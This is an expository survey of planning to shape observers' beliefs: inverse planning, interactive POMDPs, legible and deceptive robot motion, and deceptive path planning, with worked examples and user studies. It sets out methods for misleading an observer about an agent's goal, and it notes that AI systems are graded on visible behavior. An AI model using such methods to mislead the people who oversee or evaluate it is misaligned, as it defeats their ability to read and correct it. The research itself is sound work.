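# Planning to shape other agents' beliefs through deception and signaling

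## How an observer reads goals and beliefs from actions

An agent that others are watching can choose its actions partly to influence what they believe. A robot can swing its arm wide so that a person sees early which object it is reaching for. A house buyer can feign indifference to bring the price down, and a shop chain can fight its first competitor at a loss to deter the next. Researchers in artificial intelligence, robotics, cognitive science and economics study this behavior under different names, but their models share a structure. One agent has a goal or some knowledge that another agent, the observer, cannot see. The observer updates her beliefs as she watches the first agent act, and the first agent takes those updates into account when it plans.

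An agent can plan its actions to inform an observer or to mislead her, and the mathematics is largely the same in both cases. This has become a practical concern for AI systems, because people train and grade them on their visible behavior. Models of this planning all start with what the observer infers from what she sees.

### From steps to goals

A man enters a hall with two doors in the far wall. Both are four steps ahead of him, with door A two steps to the left and door B two steps to the right. With each move he can step left, right or ahead. An observer knows that he wants one of the doors and at first thinks the two equally likely. If he steps left, how much more likely should she think it is that he wants door A?

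She needs a model of how people walk. The usual one is softmax choice, in which better steps are likelier but not certain:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a, g))

The left side is the probability that a walker at position s with goal g takes step a. Q is the value of the step: here, minus the length of his whole route if he takes it and then goes on by the shortest way. The number β sets how efficient the observer takes him to be. At zero he wanders at random, and as β grows he comes closer to never wasting a step. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from the step to the goal:

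P(g | s, a) ∝ P(a | s, g) · P(g)

With β = 1 the first step works out like this.

| First step | Route to A | Chance if he wants A | Route to B | Chance if he wants B | Her belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 0.468 | 8 | 0.063 | 88% |
| Ahead | 6 | 0.468 | 6 | 0.468 | 50% |
| Right | 8 | 0.063 | 6 | 0.468 | 12% |

One step to the left raises the observer's belief that the walker is heading for the left door from 50% to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. A step ahead doesn't change her belief, since it lies on a shortest route to both doors. The size of the change depends heavily on β. At β = 0.25, the same step left would raise her belief only to 62%, because a careless walker might take it even when heading for the other door. At β = 3, it would make her almost certain.

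People reason in roughly this way, at least in simple mazes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving among three marked goals, told them the dot was an alien with a destination, and paused the animation to ask which goal it was heading for. A softmax model that let the alien occasionally change its goal correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings, against 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. A crude rule, that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96, so most of the scenes hardly test the theory. In the more informative scenes, the last few moves fit two goals and only the path as a whole favored one, and people used the whole path. They also drew conclusions from routes the alien did not take. When it walked around a wall that had a gap in it, they rated the goal straight through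 the gap as less likely.

Softmax choice has a known weakness. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which draws the same kind of inference from descriptions in words, describes softmax as a standard choice that accounts for unsystematic errors but not other forms of imperfect rationality. For example, a man who always keeps to the left-hand wall would unintentionally mislead an observer who assumes softmax choice.

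Actions can also reveal what someone believes. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives the general formula, which inverts the softmax model to infer goal and belief together. Suppose the café used to be behind door A and the library behind door B, but they swapped places last week. The observer thinks it 80% likely that the man wants coffee and 50% likely that he has heard about the swap. He steps left, towards door A. He may want coffee and not know about the swap, or he may know about it and want a book. When the observer works through the four combinations of goal and belief using the numbers from the table, her probability that he wants coffee stays at exactly 80%, while her probability that he knows about the swap falls from 50% to 27%.

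### The walker who knows the calculation

Suppose the man knows how the observer interprets his actions. He wants door A, and he can reach it by several six-step routes. If he goes left first, she is nearly sure of his goal after two steps. If he goes straight ahead first, her belief in door A is still 50% when he reaches the far wall. If he starts to the right, his route is two steps longer, but her belief in door A drops to 12%. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses the same idea to animate characters whose intentions viewers will read correctly. It calls this way of choosing actions "inverse inverse planning" because the viewer inverts a planner and the animator inverts the viewer.

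So far he has no reason to care what the observer believes. Suppose that after his first step she goes to the door she thinks likelier, tossing a coin if she cannot tell, and waits there. Suppose also that he would dislike meeting her as much as walking six extra steps. Counted in steps, the total is then 12 for stepping left (six steps and a certain meeting), 9 for stepping ahead (six steps and an even chance of a meeting), and 8 for stepping right (eight steps and no meeting), so he bluffs by stepping right. If he would dislike the meeting by less than four steps' worth, he goes straight ahead instead. If he would like to meet her, by the same six steps' worth, the totals become 0, 3 and 8, and he steps left, which is the most revealing step he has.

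His objective counts only steps and meetings, with no term for her beliefs and no reward or penalty for honesty or lying. Her beliefs matter to him because they determine where she goes, so he informs her if he gains from her being right and misleads her if he loses from it.

### Planning with hidden states and other minds

The standard formal model of planning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent always knows which state it is in and looks for the policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, with the highest expected total reward. The man in the hall faces a problem of this kind when considered by himself.

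The observer does not, because part of her state, the man's goal, is hidden. Her problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and the probability of each one given the state and the action. She acts on a belief b, a probability distribution over states, and updates it after each action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s), with the sum running over the old states s

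The observer updates her belief by predicting how the world has changed and then correcting that prediction with what she saw. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that the belief contains everything in her history that is relevant to the best decision, so she can plan over beliefs as if they were ordinary states.

An agent can weigh the value of more information against the penalty for gathering it. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) uses an older puzzle in which one door hides a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening has a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After one growl, opening the other door has an expected reward of −6.5. After two growls from the same side, the agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and the expected reward rises to about 6.7. A good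 plan is therefore to listen again after the first growl before opening a door.

A POMDP has no proper place for other people, though. Their actions enter as noise in the way the world changes, so an agent cannot learn what they want or plan for what they will think. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's remedy is the interactive POMDP, which enlarges the state:

interactive state = (physical state, type of the other agent)

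The other agent's type is all the private information that affects her choices: her payoffs, what she can do and perceive, and her own beliefs. Her beliefs may be about the first agent, so the agents' beliefs can become nested. The first agent therefore takes two additional steps when it updates its beliefs. It predicts her action from her type, and it infers what she must have observed and how that changed her beliefs.

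Their framework assumes that no agent can change another's beliefs directly. An agent can only change what the other observes, and the other then updates her own beliefs. The framework allows an agent's rewards to depend on the other's beliefs, but they expect that usually only the physical state will matter. In that case, shaping a belief helps only through what the believer then does, as with the man who wants an unguarded door.

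### Levels of modeling

The nesting must stop at some level. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) number the levels from −1 in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, and there is an example of each in the hall.

A level −1 walker heads for his door by softmax choice and has no model of the observer. A level 0 observer assumes she is watching such a walker, so her beliefs are those in the table. A level 1 walker simulates how that observer would respond to each step he could take, and chooses accordingly. If he dislikes meeting her as much as walking six extra steps, his softmax choice uses effective route lengths of 12, 9 and 8 instead of the plain ones, and he steps away from his door 72% of the time and towards it 1% of the time. A level 2 observer expects this, so when she sees him step to the right, she is 98% confident that he wants the door on the left.

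The same step thus moves a level 0 observer's estimate to 12% and a level 2 observer's to 98%. Deeper reasoning doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the man is a level −1 walker, the level 2 observer will mistake his honest first step for a bluff and go to the wrong door.

The numbering of levels varies between papers. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start at level 0, with an agent that treats others as noise. They also let an agent consider all the levels below its own, while Alon and colleagues have it consider only the next one down. *Nested Reasoning About Autonomous Agents Using Probabilistic Programs* (Seaman, van de Meent and Wingate, 2018) gives a richer example, set on a map of the city of Bremen. A chaser with a 45-degree field of view plans against a runner who avoids the routes where a naive chaser, picking destinations at random, would probably see him. On the scale that starts at −1, the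 naive chaser is at level −1, the runner at level 0 and the real chaser at level 1.

The level 0 observer cannot consider that the man may be bluffing, because her only hypotheses are two types of level −1 walker, one who wants A and one who wants B. A level 1 walker's type includes a belief about her and how she interprets steps. To consider that type, she would need a model of him that contained a model of herself. That would make her a level 2 observer, who still could not model a level 3 walker. To remove the limit, an agent's model of the other would have to contain a full model of the agent itself, including that very model. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) defines the interactive state of a level k agent as the physical state paired with a type of level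 k − 1, so the agent cannot represent anything deeper. Such an agent can still notice that what it sees fits none of its hypotheses, without understanding why. Game theorists mostly avoid this hierarchy of levels by looking for an equilibrium, in which strategies and beliefs are consistent with one another.

Computation also grows exponentially with the number of levels. With M candidate models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l POMDPs, and no general method solves even one of them exactly when the horizon is infinite. Recent systems therefore use approximations. For example, *NestRL* (2026), a training method for AI systems that work with people, trains each level against fixed policies from the level below and replaces the explicit belief update with a learned summary of the interaction so far.

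### Signaling, concealment and deception

The man's three possible first steps correspond to three kinds of behavior. Stepping left towards his door is signaling: the observer learns something true. Stepping ahead in order to keep her guessing is concealment. Stepping right so that she will believe in door B is deception, because he means her to hold a belief that he knows to be false. Intention is part of the definition. About 6% of level −1 walkers who want door A also step right, out of carelessness, and they leave a level 0 observer with the same false belief without deceiving her. (Stating the intention precisely, in terms of cause and effect, takes more machinery.)

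Papers on automated planning often define deception differently. In *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), by Masters and Sardina, a step is truthful only if it leaves the real goal more probable than every other, and any other step is deceptive. A tie therefore counts as deception, as would the man's step ahead. Masters and Sardina distinguish "simulation", showing the false, from "dissimulation", hiding the real, though *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of the field, swaps the two terms. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, defines deceptive planning as making a plan whose final goal an observer cannot determine, which is concealment. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) also counts maximizing ambiguity as deception. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) does not use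 the word and treats goal legibility and goal obfuscation, roughly signaling and concealment, as exact opposites within one planning problem.

The difference matters because at 50% the observer knows she is uncertain and can wait or look for other evidence, whereas at 12% she has no warning that she should.

### Measuring what an action reveals

Mutual information is how much seeing one quantity, such as an action, reduces uncertainty about another, such as a goal, on average. The observer in the hall starts with one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss, and the first step of a level −1 walker removes about a quarter of it. If a walker always goes straight ahead first, whichever door he wants, the mutual information is zero.

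KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It can show how much a step changed the observer's beliefs by comparing her beliefs before and after it. The divergence is 0.47 bits for a step to the left and 0 bits for a step ahead.

Neither the mutual information between a sender's goal and his action nor the size of the change in the receiver's belief is enough to identify a lie. Consider a man who always steps away from the door he wants. The mutual information between his goal and his first step is one bit, the maximum, because anyone who knew his habit could infer his goal with certainty. A level 0 observer does not know his habit, so her belief moves in the wrong direction, by the same 0.47 bits as it would for an honest step. To detect the deception, Alon and colleagues also compute the KL divergence between the sender's actual behaviour and the behaviour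 the receiver assumes. On the first step, this is about 4 bits for the man who always bluffs and 1.1 bits for one who always steps towards his door.

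## A robot arm reaching for one of two bottles

The man in the hall cares about the observer's belief only because it determines where she goes. A robot's designer can instead make the observer's belief part of the robot's objective. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two bottles that stand close together, while a person across the table waits to pick up the other one. The arm can take the shortest path, which leaves her unsure of its target for much of the reach, or a slightly longer path that shows her the target early.

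Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties of such motion that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Predictable motion is what an observer would expect if she already knew the goal. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and correctly. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, expressed the difference using Bayes' rule: a predictable path maximizes P(path | goal), and a legible path maximizes P(goal | path). The same path does both when an efficient way to reach one goal would make no sense for any other, as when the goals are at opposite ends of a corridor. When the goals are close together, as the bottles are, the most predictable path is not the most legible one.

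### From part of a path to a goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, apply softmax choice to whole paths, so that a path's probability falls exponentially with its cost C, which might be its length. The observer has seen the path from the start S to the hand's present position Q. To find how probable that is if the robot wants bottle G, she would add up the probabilities of all paths to G that begin this way, and divide by the total for all paths from S to G. These sums are hard to compute for a real arm. Dragan and Srinivasa treat the cost as quadratic, which lets them replace each sum with the term for its cheapest path. Bayes' rule then gives:

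P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) · P(G)

V_G(S) and V_G(Q) are the costs of the lowest-cost paths to bottle G from the start and from Q. The exponent is minus the extra cost of reaching G by way of the observed path, so the more wasteful the motion would be as a way of reaching a bottle, the less likely that bottle becomes. The cost of the path so far is the same for both bottles and cancels, so her belief depends on where the hand is, not how it got there.

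In this example, the bottles are 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. The arm's goal is the bottle on the right, and a path's cost is its length, with one unit for every 4 cm. The table compares four paths, each made of two straight segments that meet 10 cm ahead of the start, where the observer guesses which bottle the arm is reaching for.

| Where the hand is after moving 10 cm ahead | Whole path | Probability of the path if she knows the goal, relative to the straight path | Her belief in the right-hand bottle |
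|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 cm right (the straight path) | 41.2 cm | 1 | 60% |
| 10 cm right | 44.1 cm | 0.48 | 82% |
| In the center | 41.6 cm | 0.91 | 50% |
| 10 cm left | 50.2 cm | 0.11 | 18% |

The straight path is the most predictable, but it leaves the observer only 60% confident in the correct bottle. A path 3 cm longer raises her confidence to 82%, although someone who knew the goal would find it half as likely as the straight one. A path 4 mm longer than the straight one keeps her at 50%. The path that misleads her is 9 cm longer than the straight one because the hand has to come back to the correct bottle.

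### One quantity with two signs

To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the observer's belief in the true goal over the time the motion takes:

legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments. A simple choice is T − t, where T is the duration of the motion. A planner starts from the straight path and gradually bends it in whatever direction raises the score. When the target is the right-hand bottle, the resulting path swings to the right. Dragan points out in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that animators have long used exaggeration for the same purpose, but that nobody had programmed it into the robot.

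Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, get deception from the same probability. Their deceptive robot chooses its path to minimize

∫ P(true goal | path up to t) dt

This is the legibility score with its sign reversed, apart from the extra weight on early moments. With only two bottles, lowering the probability of the true target raises the probability of the other by the same amount, so hiding the right-hand bottle is the same problem as making the left-hand one legible, until the arm has to turn back. A team that can make a robot's goal clear could therefore make the robot mislead with very few changes. A robot can also use the same calculation to notice when a motion would accidentally deceive someone, and avoid that motion.

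When a third bottle stands midway between the other two and the arm wants it, the straight path is the most legible one, since a bend in either direction would suggest an outer bottle. An arm that wants to hide its interest in the right-hand bottle has two decoys to choose from. In the example, moving 10 cm to the left gives the left-hand bottle a probability of 58%, the middle one 29% and the true one 13%. Moving up the center makes the middle bottle the most likely goal, but with only 36% against 32% for the true one. The left-hand decoy is more convincing but requires a much longer path. With three bottles, minimizing belief in the true goal and maximizing belief in a particular decoy are different problems, and Dragan and colleagues leave open how to find the best decoy quickly.

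The decoy can also move. In simulations in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), an agent heads towards a moving false goal, or follows the moving line midway between the false and true goals, before turning to the true one. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies the legible version of the calculation to plans made of discrete actions, to find the plan that brings the observer's beliefs about the goal closest to the truth.

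### When exaggeration stops working

The legibility formula becomes unreliable when a planner exaggerates the motion too much. If the hand in the example swings 30 cm to the right, the path grows to 68 cm and the formula puts the observer's belief at 97%. A real person might conclude that the arm is broken or is reaching for something else. The formula can't represent that conclusion because its probabilities cover only the two bottles and must add up to one. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) prove that with two goals and a common measure of cost, the squared speed added up over the path, the planner can keep bending the path without limit. They therefore cap the path's cost and call the paths below the cap a "trust region", because the model of the observer can still be trusted there.

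Their 2014 article reports tests of both ideas. To test the basic distinction, they recruited 432 people online and showed them videos in which a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head was out of the frame made a straight or an exaggerated reach. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal.

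On average, the straight path matched expectations better, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but people expected HERB's exaggerated path at least as much as its straight one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would move, each imagined a different path. One thought its big hand would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would move one joint at a time. An observer's idea of an efficient path therefore depends on what she believes about the robot's body, so the formula has to be based on her idea of efficiency rather than the engineer's.

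People scored 6.75 when the arm took an exaggerated path and 5.73 when it took a straight one, on a measure that combined speed and correctness. Random guessing would score 2.5. The choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores between people.

In the test of the ceiling, 297 people watched a dot follow a path generated under one of seven limits on extra cost, ranging from 0 to 320. Legibility rose up to a limit of 40 and then leveled off. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall at high limits, but it did not fall significantly. However, people who saw the most extreme path tended to answer either at once or at the end, which suggested that the middle of the path confused them. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of the path. They were more confident and more often right at a limit of 40 than at either extreme, and at 320 they were more inclined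 to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

Dragan's thesis adds a study in which people shared a physical task with a robot, which tests whether legibility helps people get work done in a way that videos can't. Legible motion led to more efficient and fluent teamwork than predictable motion, and predictable motion led to better teamwork than motion planned without considering an observer. The gap between legible and predictable motion was the smaller of the two differences.

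### How people deceive with motion

Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa ran seven studies of deception. They began by asking six novices and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot. In 67% of the novices' drawings for the main layouts, the dot exaggerated its motion towards the wrong goal. In 14% it alternated between suggesting each goal, in about 5% it stayed ambiguous for as long as possible, and in another 7% it went to the wrong goal first.

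Dragan and colleagues call all of these deceptive, though under a stricter definition ambiguity is concealment rather than deception. The planner uses the same probability to generate each of the three main strategies. To exaggerate, it maximizes the observer's belief in a decoy. To switch, it maximizes her belief in one goal and then the other, on a schedule. To stay ambiguous, it keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as it can. Exaggeration lowers her belief in the true goal the most, which may be why people chose it so often.

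The planner's exaggerated path fooled people about as well as a professional animator's. In the second study, 234 people each saw a video clip of one path, cut off at an early, middle or late point, and guessed the goal. The planner's path, the animator's and one novice's all misled more people than a straight path did. Of the three, the planner's smooth curve revealed the goal soonest, and 65% of the people who saw its late clip guessed correctly. The novice's path misled people longest because it made the dot hover around the wrong goal before moving on, which the planner's objective didn't produce.

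A third study, with 313 people, compared the three strategies. Exaggeration misled the most people, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Many viewers of the ambiguous path were unsure, which was the purpose of that path. But a surprising number were confident that the dot was "clearly" moving towards one of the goals when it was going straight up the middle. Concealment can therefore create a false belief even when it is designed only to create doubt.

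The results held when 120 people watched a real robot arm with seven joints reach for one of two bottles. Some of the people it misled explained their reasoning in the model's terms, saying that the first movement would have been inefficient if the robot had been reaching for the other bottle. The researchers also asked six people to deceive with their own arms, and three of them exaggerated their movements much as the robot had. Another said that exaggerating in a game would make an opponent suspicious.

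Deception also changed what people thought of the robot. Twelve people played a game in which they had to work out which bottle the arm would grab and take it first. After two practice rounds of straight reaches, the arm deceived them once. Seven players thought the deception was intentional. Of the other five, two attributed the motion to a programmer, and three gave a mechanical reason, such as the arm needing to stretch. After the deception, players rated the robot a better adversary and trusted it less. One player trusted it as much as before because it had broken no rule, but others said they trusted it less because they now knew it could trick them. Trust seemed to fall more among players who thought the deception was intentional, but groups of seven and five are too small to be sure.

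### Deceiving the same person six times

When there are only two goals, an observer who knows that the robot always exaggerates towards the decoy can infer that it wants the other bottle. Dragan and colleagues model repeated encounters as a game in which the observer scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and the robot's score is the negative of hers. If the robot lies with probability q, an observer who trusts its motion expects to score 1 − 2q, and one who always guesses the opposite expects 2q − 1. Unless q is one half, one of these policies has a positive expected score. At one half, each motion still points clearly to one bottle, but the mutual information between motion and goal is zero.

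In the seventh study, 51 people each played six rounds against a dot. In every round they saw the first half of its path, guessed its goal, and then watched the rest. For one group, the dot always exaggerated its motion towards the decoy, and for another, its motion always stayed ambiguous. For the third group, the dot's motion was deceptive in the first round, when nobody expected it, and after that was equally likely to be deceptive or to point clearly to the true goal.

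Exaggeration fooled everyone in the first round, while ambiguity fooled about 40%. By the sixth round, ambiguity fooled significantly more people than exaggeration. The mixed strategy produced more wrong guesses over the six rounds than either other strategy. People kept believing the dot's motion, apparently because it was sometimes accurate, so later deceptive motions still worked.

The size of that advantage was partly due to chance. The mixed sequence happened to contain four deceptive rounds and two honest ones, so a person who trusted every motion would have been wrong four times out of six. Dragan and colleagues expect the advantage to fade over many more rounds, as people learn to guess at random and are right half the time. The mixed strategy fooled people more than half the time because they were slow to stop trusting the robot's motions.

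### Observers who walk, correct or steer

Most of these observers only watched, but a person who meets a robot in a hallway is also walking towards it. Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk back and forth along a laboratory hallway 2 meters wide while a wheeled robot repeatedly came the other way. The robot's destination was always clear, so making it legible did not help. Because people were walking towards the robot, they needed to know on which side it would pass.

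Goyal and colleagues measured how long before their closest approach the robot and the walker were on courses that would keep them at least 80 cm apart. The time was only 0.08 seconds with a planner that made the destination legible, 0.28 seconds with no legibility term, and between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds with the three planners that signaled a passing side. People also rated the two planners that adapted their choice of side to the walker as the most competent. The researchers added the timing measure after the fact. The robots that signaled a side also did more of the swerving, so clear signals may not explain the whole gain. But the one planner that signaled a randomly chosen side still resolved conflicts almost a second earlier than the planner without legibility.

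Distraction should weaken any signal, and the model represents an inattentive observer with a lower β. In a second study, 45 other people walked the same hallway while listening to a recorded passage and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings no longer differed between the planners, but conflicts ended earlier with the two adaptive planners, 2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach, compared with 0.81 seconds without legibility. Legible motion seems to have guided how people walked even though it did not affect their ratings.

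Legibility helped people less when they had to catch a robot's mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm as it placed 64 colored shapes into matching holes, and to push it onto the right course when necessary. The arm was set to succeed in 75% of its attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. It moved legibly, predictably or illegibly. When moving illegibly, it first headed for holes other than its target.

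The robot's record had a large effect on how well people told coming failures from successes, but its style of motion had no significant effect. People did not correct 11% of the poor robot's failures, compared with 3% of the good robot's, and they needlessly corrected 10% of the good robot's successes, compared with 2% of the poor robot's. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt. A robot that treats a lack of correction as approval would therefore learn some of its failures as correct behavior. Each of the six groups had only ten people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect of legible motion.

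A robot can also make its beliefs legible. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, worked on arms that people with motor impairments steer with a joystick. The arm infers which object the user wants and helps her reach it, but she can't see what it has inferred, so she may keep steering when she could let go. The planner gives each possible movement a legibility score:

log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | likeliest other goal)

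The robot then chooses the movement with the best weighted sum of legibility and progress. In a simulation study with 20 people and a study with 15 people using a physical arm, users understood the robot's beliefs better and put in less effort than with ordinary assistance. The method is also meant to help when the robot has guessed wrong. The arm then moves clearly towards the wrong object, which is an honest signal of a mistaken belief, so the user can correct it sooner.

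### One dial and several observers

Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, controlled the whole range of behavior with a single setting from −1 to 1. They generated many curved paths and ranked them by how strongly each indicates the true goal, with extra weight on early points. They then trained a diffusion model, a type of generative model best known for producing images, to draw a path for any setting.

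Shi and colleagues describe a setting of 1 as most legible, 0 as predictable and −1 as most ambiguous. However, their formula gives the lowest scores to paths that make the wrong goal look likely, so −1 is closer to deception than to ambiguity. As the setting drops from 1 to −1, the arm goes from signaling its goal to concealing it, and then to moving misleadingly. The researchers tested the system in simulation, without human observers.

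A single dial is no use when a robot wants to inform one observer and mislead another. What each of them can see then becomes important. Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, had already planned paths for a restaurant robot that count only the stretches within the customer's field of view. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, give every observer both a region she can see and a motive, from −1 for hostile to 1 for friendly. The robot maximizes a sum over observers:

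Σ (friendly) motive × legibility of what she sees + Σ (hostile) |motive| × illegibility of what she sees

Illegibility is the higher of two scores, one for suggesting a decoy goal and one for keeping all goals about equally likely. In practice, the planner creates ambiguity by keeping the robot out of a hostile observer's sight.

When one friendly observer sees only part of the area, the path that would be most legible in full view never enters the part she sees. The new planner's path goes through that part and lets her identify the goal after 65% of the path, compared with 75% for a straight line. In a scene with two friendly and two hostile observers, the planner does best by keeping the arm out of the hostile observers' view until it is near the goal and moving it legibly where the friendly observers can see it. Using a decoy in the same scene also misleads one of the friendly observers,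 whose legibility score is 0.09 instead of 0.35.

The robot can treat observers differently only to the extent that they see different parts of its path. When a friendly and a hostile observer watch the same stretch, both apply the same formula to the same motion, so the planner favors the stronger of its two aims, informing the friendly observer or deceiving the hostile one. Yammanuru and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with stationary observers who never share information or learn that the robot may be trying to deceive them.

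## A traveler hiding a destination

A traveler crossing a map gives an observer far more steps to interpret than a reaching arm does, and has many more routes to choose from. Masters and Sardina describe a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places, while an enemy waits to learn where to send an assassin. The convoy tries to hide its destination for as long as possible without driving too far out of its way. Researchers call this problem deceptive path planning, although many of its solutions are closer to concealment than to deception.

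### The last deceptive point

Suppose a man in a town laid out as a grid is walking to the theater, four blocks east and six blocks north of his start. An observer thinks he is equally likely to be going to the station, six blocks west and six north. A long building stands directly north of him, so he has to walk one block east or west before he can turn north alongside it. The corner behind the building is six blocks north of his start, on the street that joins the station to the theater.

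Masters and Sardina's observer recognizes goals by cost difference:

cost difference(n, g) = d(n, g) − d(s, g)

Here d is the shortest distance between two places, s is the start, n is where the traveler is now, and g is a possible goal. The lower the cost difference, the more likely the goal. The difference measures how much closer he has come to each goal, so a goal doesn't look likely merely because it was near the start. As with the arm, the observer needs to know only where he is, not how he got there, so she can work out each goal's probability at every corner in town before he sets off.

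At the corner behind the building, he is four blocks from the theater and six from the station. He has come six blocks closer to each, so both cost differences are −6 and the two goals are equally likely. If he walks one block further east, the theater becomes more likely.

Masters and Sardina call the last place on a path where the real goal is not the single most probable one the path's last deceptive point. To find how close to the real goal it can be, they look for the tipping point on the shortest route between the real goal and the decoy. If it is r blocks from the theater, it is 10 − r from the station. Setting the two cost differences equal gives r − 10 = (10 − r) − 12, so r = 4. In general:

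r = (d(real goal, decoy) + d(start, real goal) − d(start, decoy)) / 2

Any place less than four blocks from the theater is more than six from the station, so the theater is always the more likely goal there. Once the man is that close, a detour would lengthen his walk without misleading the observer, so he should go straight to the theater.

With several decoys, the smallest r sets the limit. If there were also a restaurant two blocks north of the theater, its r would be (2 + 10 − 12)/2 = 0. The man could then keep the observer unsure until he stopped walking, because the theater is on the way to the restaurant.

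Masters and Sardina measure how long a deception lasts by how far the traveler still is from the goal when it ends, not by how many steps he has taken. A man who circled the station all afternoon would deceive the observer for longer, but he would be no closer to the theater when she found out.

### Showing the station or hiding the theater

The man could take any of these four routes.

| Route | Blocks walked | Likelier goal on the way to the corner behind the building |
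|---|---|---|
| East of the building, straight to the theater | 10 | Theater from the first block (he never visits the corner) |
| To the station, then east to the theater | 22 | Station |
| East of the building, back to the corner, then to the theater | 12 | Theater |
| West of the building to the corner, then to the theater | 12 | Station |

The last three routes have the same last deceptive point, but the third reveals the theater as the man's destination for most of the walk. On the second, a person who saw him reach the station and keep walking would know at once that he was going somewhere else, but a recognizer that uses only his location would still favor the station until he reached the corner.

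Masters and Sardina tested four strategies that correspond to these choices. The first shows a false goal by going to the decoy first. The second hides the real goal by taking the shortest route to the best last deceptive point and then continuing to the goal. The third refines the second by biasing the search towards the decoy's side. The fourth refines it by discarding every place where the real goal is the most likely one. In the example, the route west of the building remains. They ran all four strategies on 50 problems from computer-game maps, each with one real goal and three decoys.

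| Strategy | Average path cost | Paths deceptive halfway to the radius | Paths deceptive just outside the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Last deceptive point first | 245.2 | 76% | 74% |
| The same, leaning towards the decoy | 245.6 | 72% | 70% |
| The same, discarding truthful places | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

Going to the decoy first made the path 74% longer, while discarding truthful places made it 15% longer, and both methods achieved complete deception. These perfect scores were guaranteed because the planner and the test used the same model of the observer, so the informative result is the difference in path length. Some shortest paths also count as deceptive because they are part of a shortest path to another goal.

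The number of deceptive steps depends on the definition. Masters and Sardina would call eight of the 12 steps on the western route deceptive, because after each of them the theater isn't the more likely goal. Price and colleagues call a step truthful if it belongs to a best plan for reaching the real goal from the agent's current state. By that test, only the first step west is deceptive, because every later step takes the man closer to the theater. Their definition doesn't need a model of the observer, and it also works for problems without a map, such as collecting keys in the right order.

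### When moves can go wrong

Masters and Sardina's traveler always ends up where he meant to go. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, plan for an agent whose moves have random outcomes, such as a driver in traffic. Their observer assumes softmax choice, and the agent pays a penalty at each place that depends on what she would believe there. To exaggerate, it uses the penalty

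1 + P(real goal) − P(likeliest decoy)

which is zero where the observer is sure of a decoy. To stay ambiguous, it adds up the differences between the goals' probabilities. The agent minimizes its expected total penalty while keeping its chance of reaching the real goal as high as possible.

The observer's belief depends only on where the agent is, so each place has a fixed penalty. This makes the task a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums and which software can solve quickly. The unknowns are the average number of times the agent takes each action in each place, and the main constraint is that the agent must leave every place as often as it enters. The agent could still linger wherever the penalty is zero, so a second linear program picks the shortest of the equally deceptive plans.

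In the first user study, 320 people each saw part of one path on a 9 × 9 grid with obstacles and guessed which of two goals it led to. The new planner's path produced ten times as many wrong guesses as the shortest path, and twice as many as a path from Dragan and colleagues' method, which bends a path gradually and can miss a better route on the far side of an obstacle. Going to the decoy goal first also worked well.

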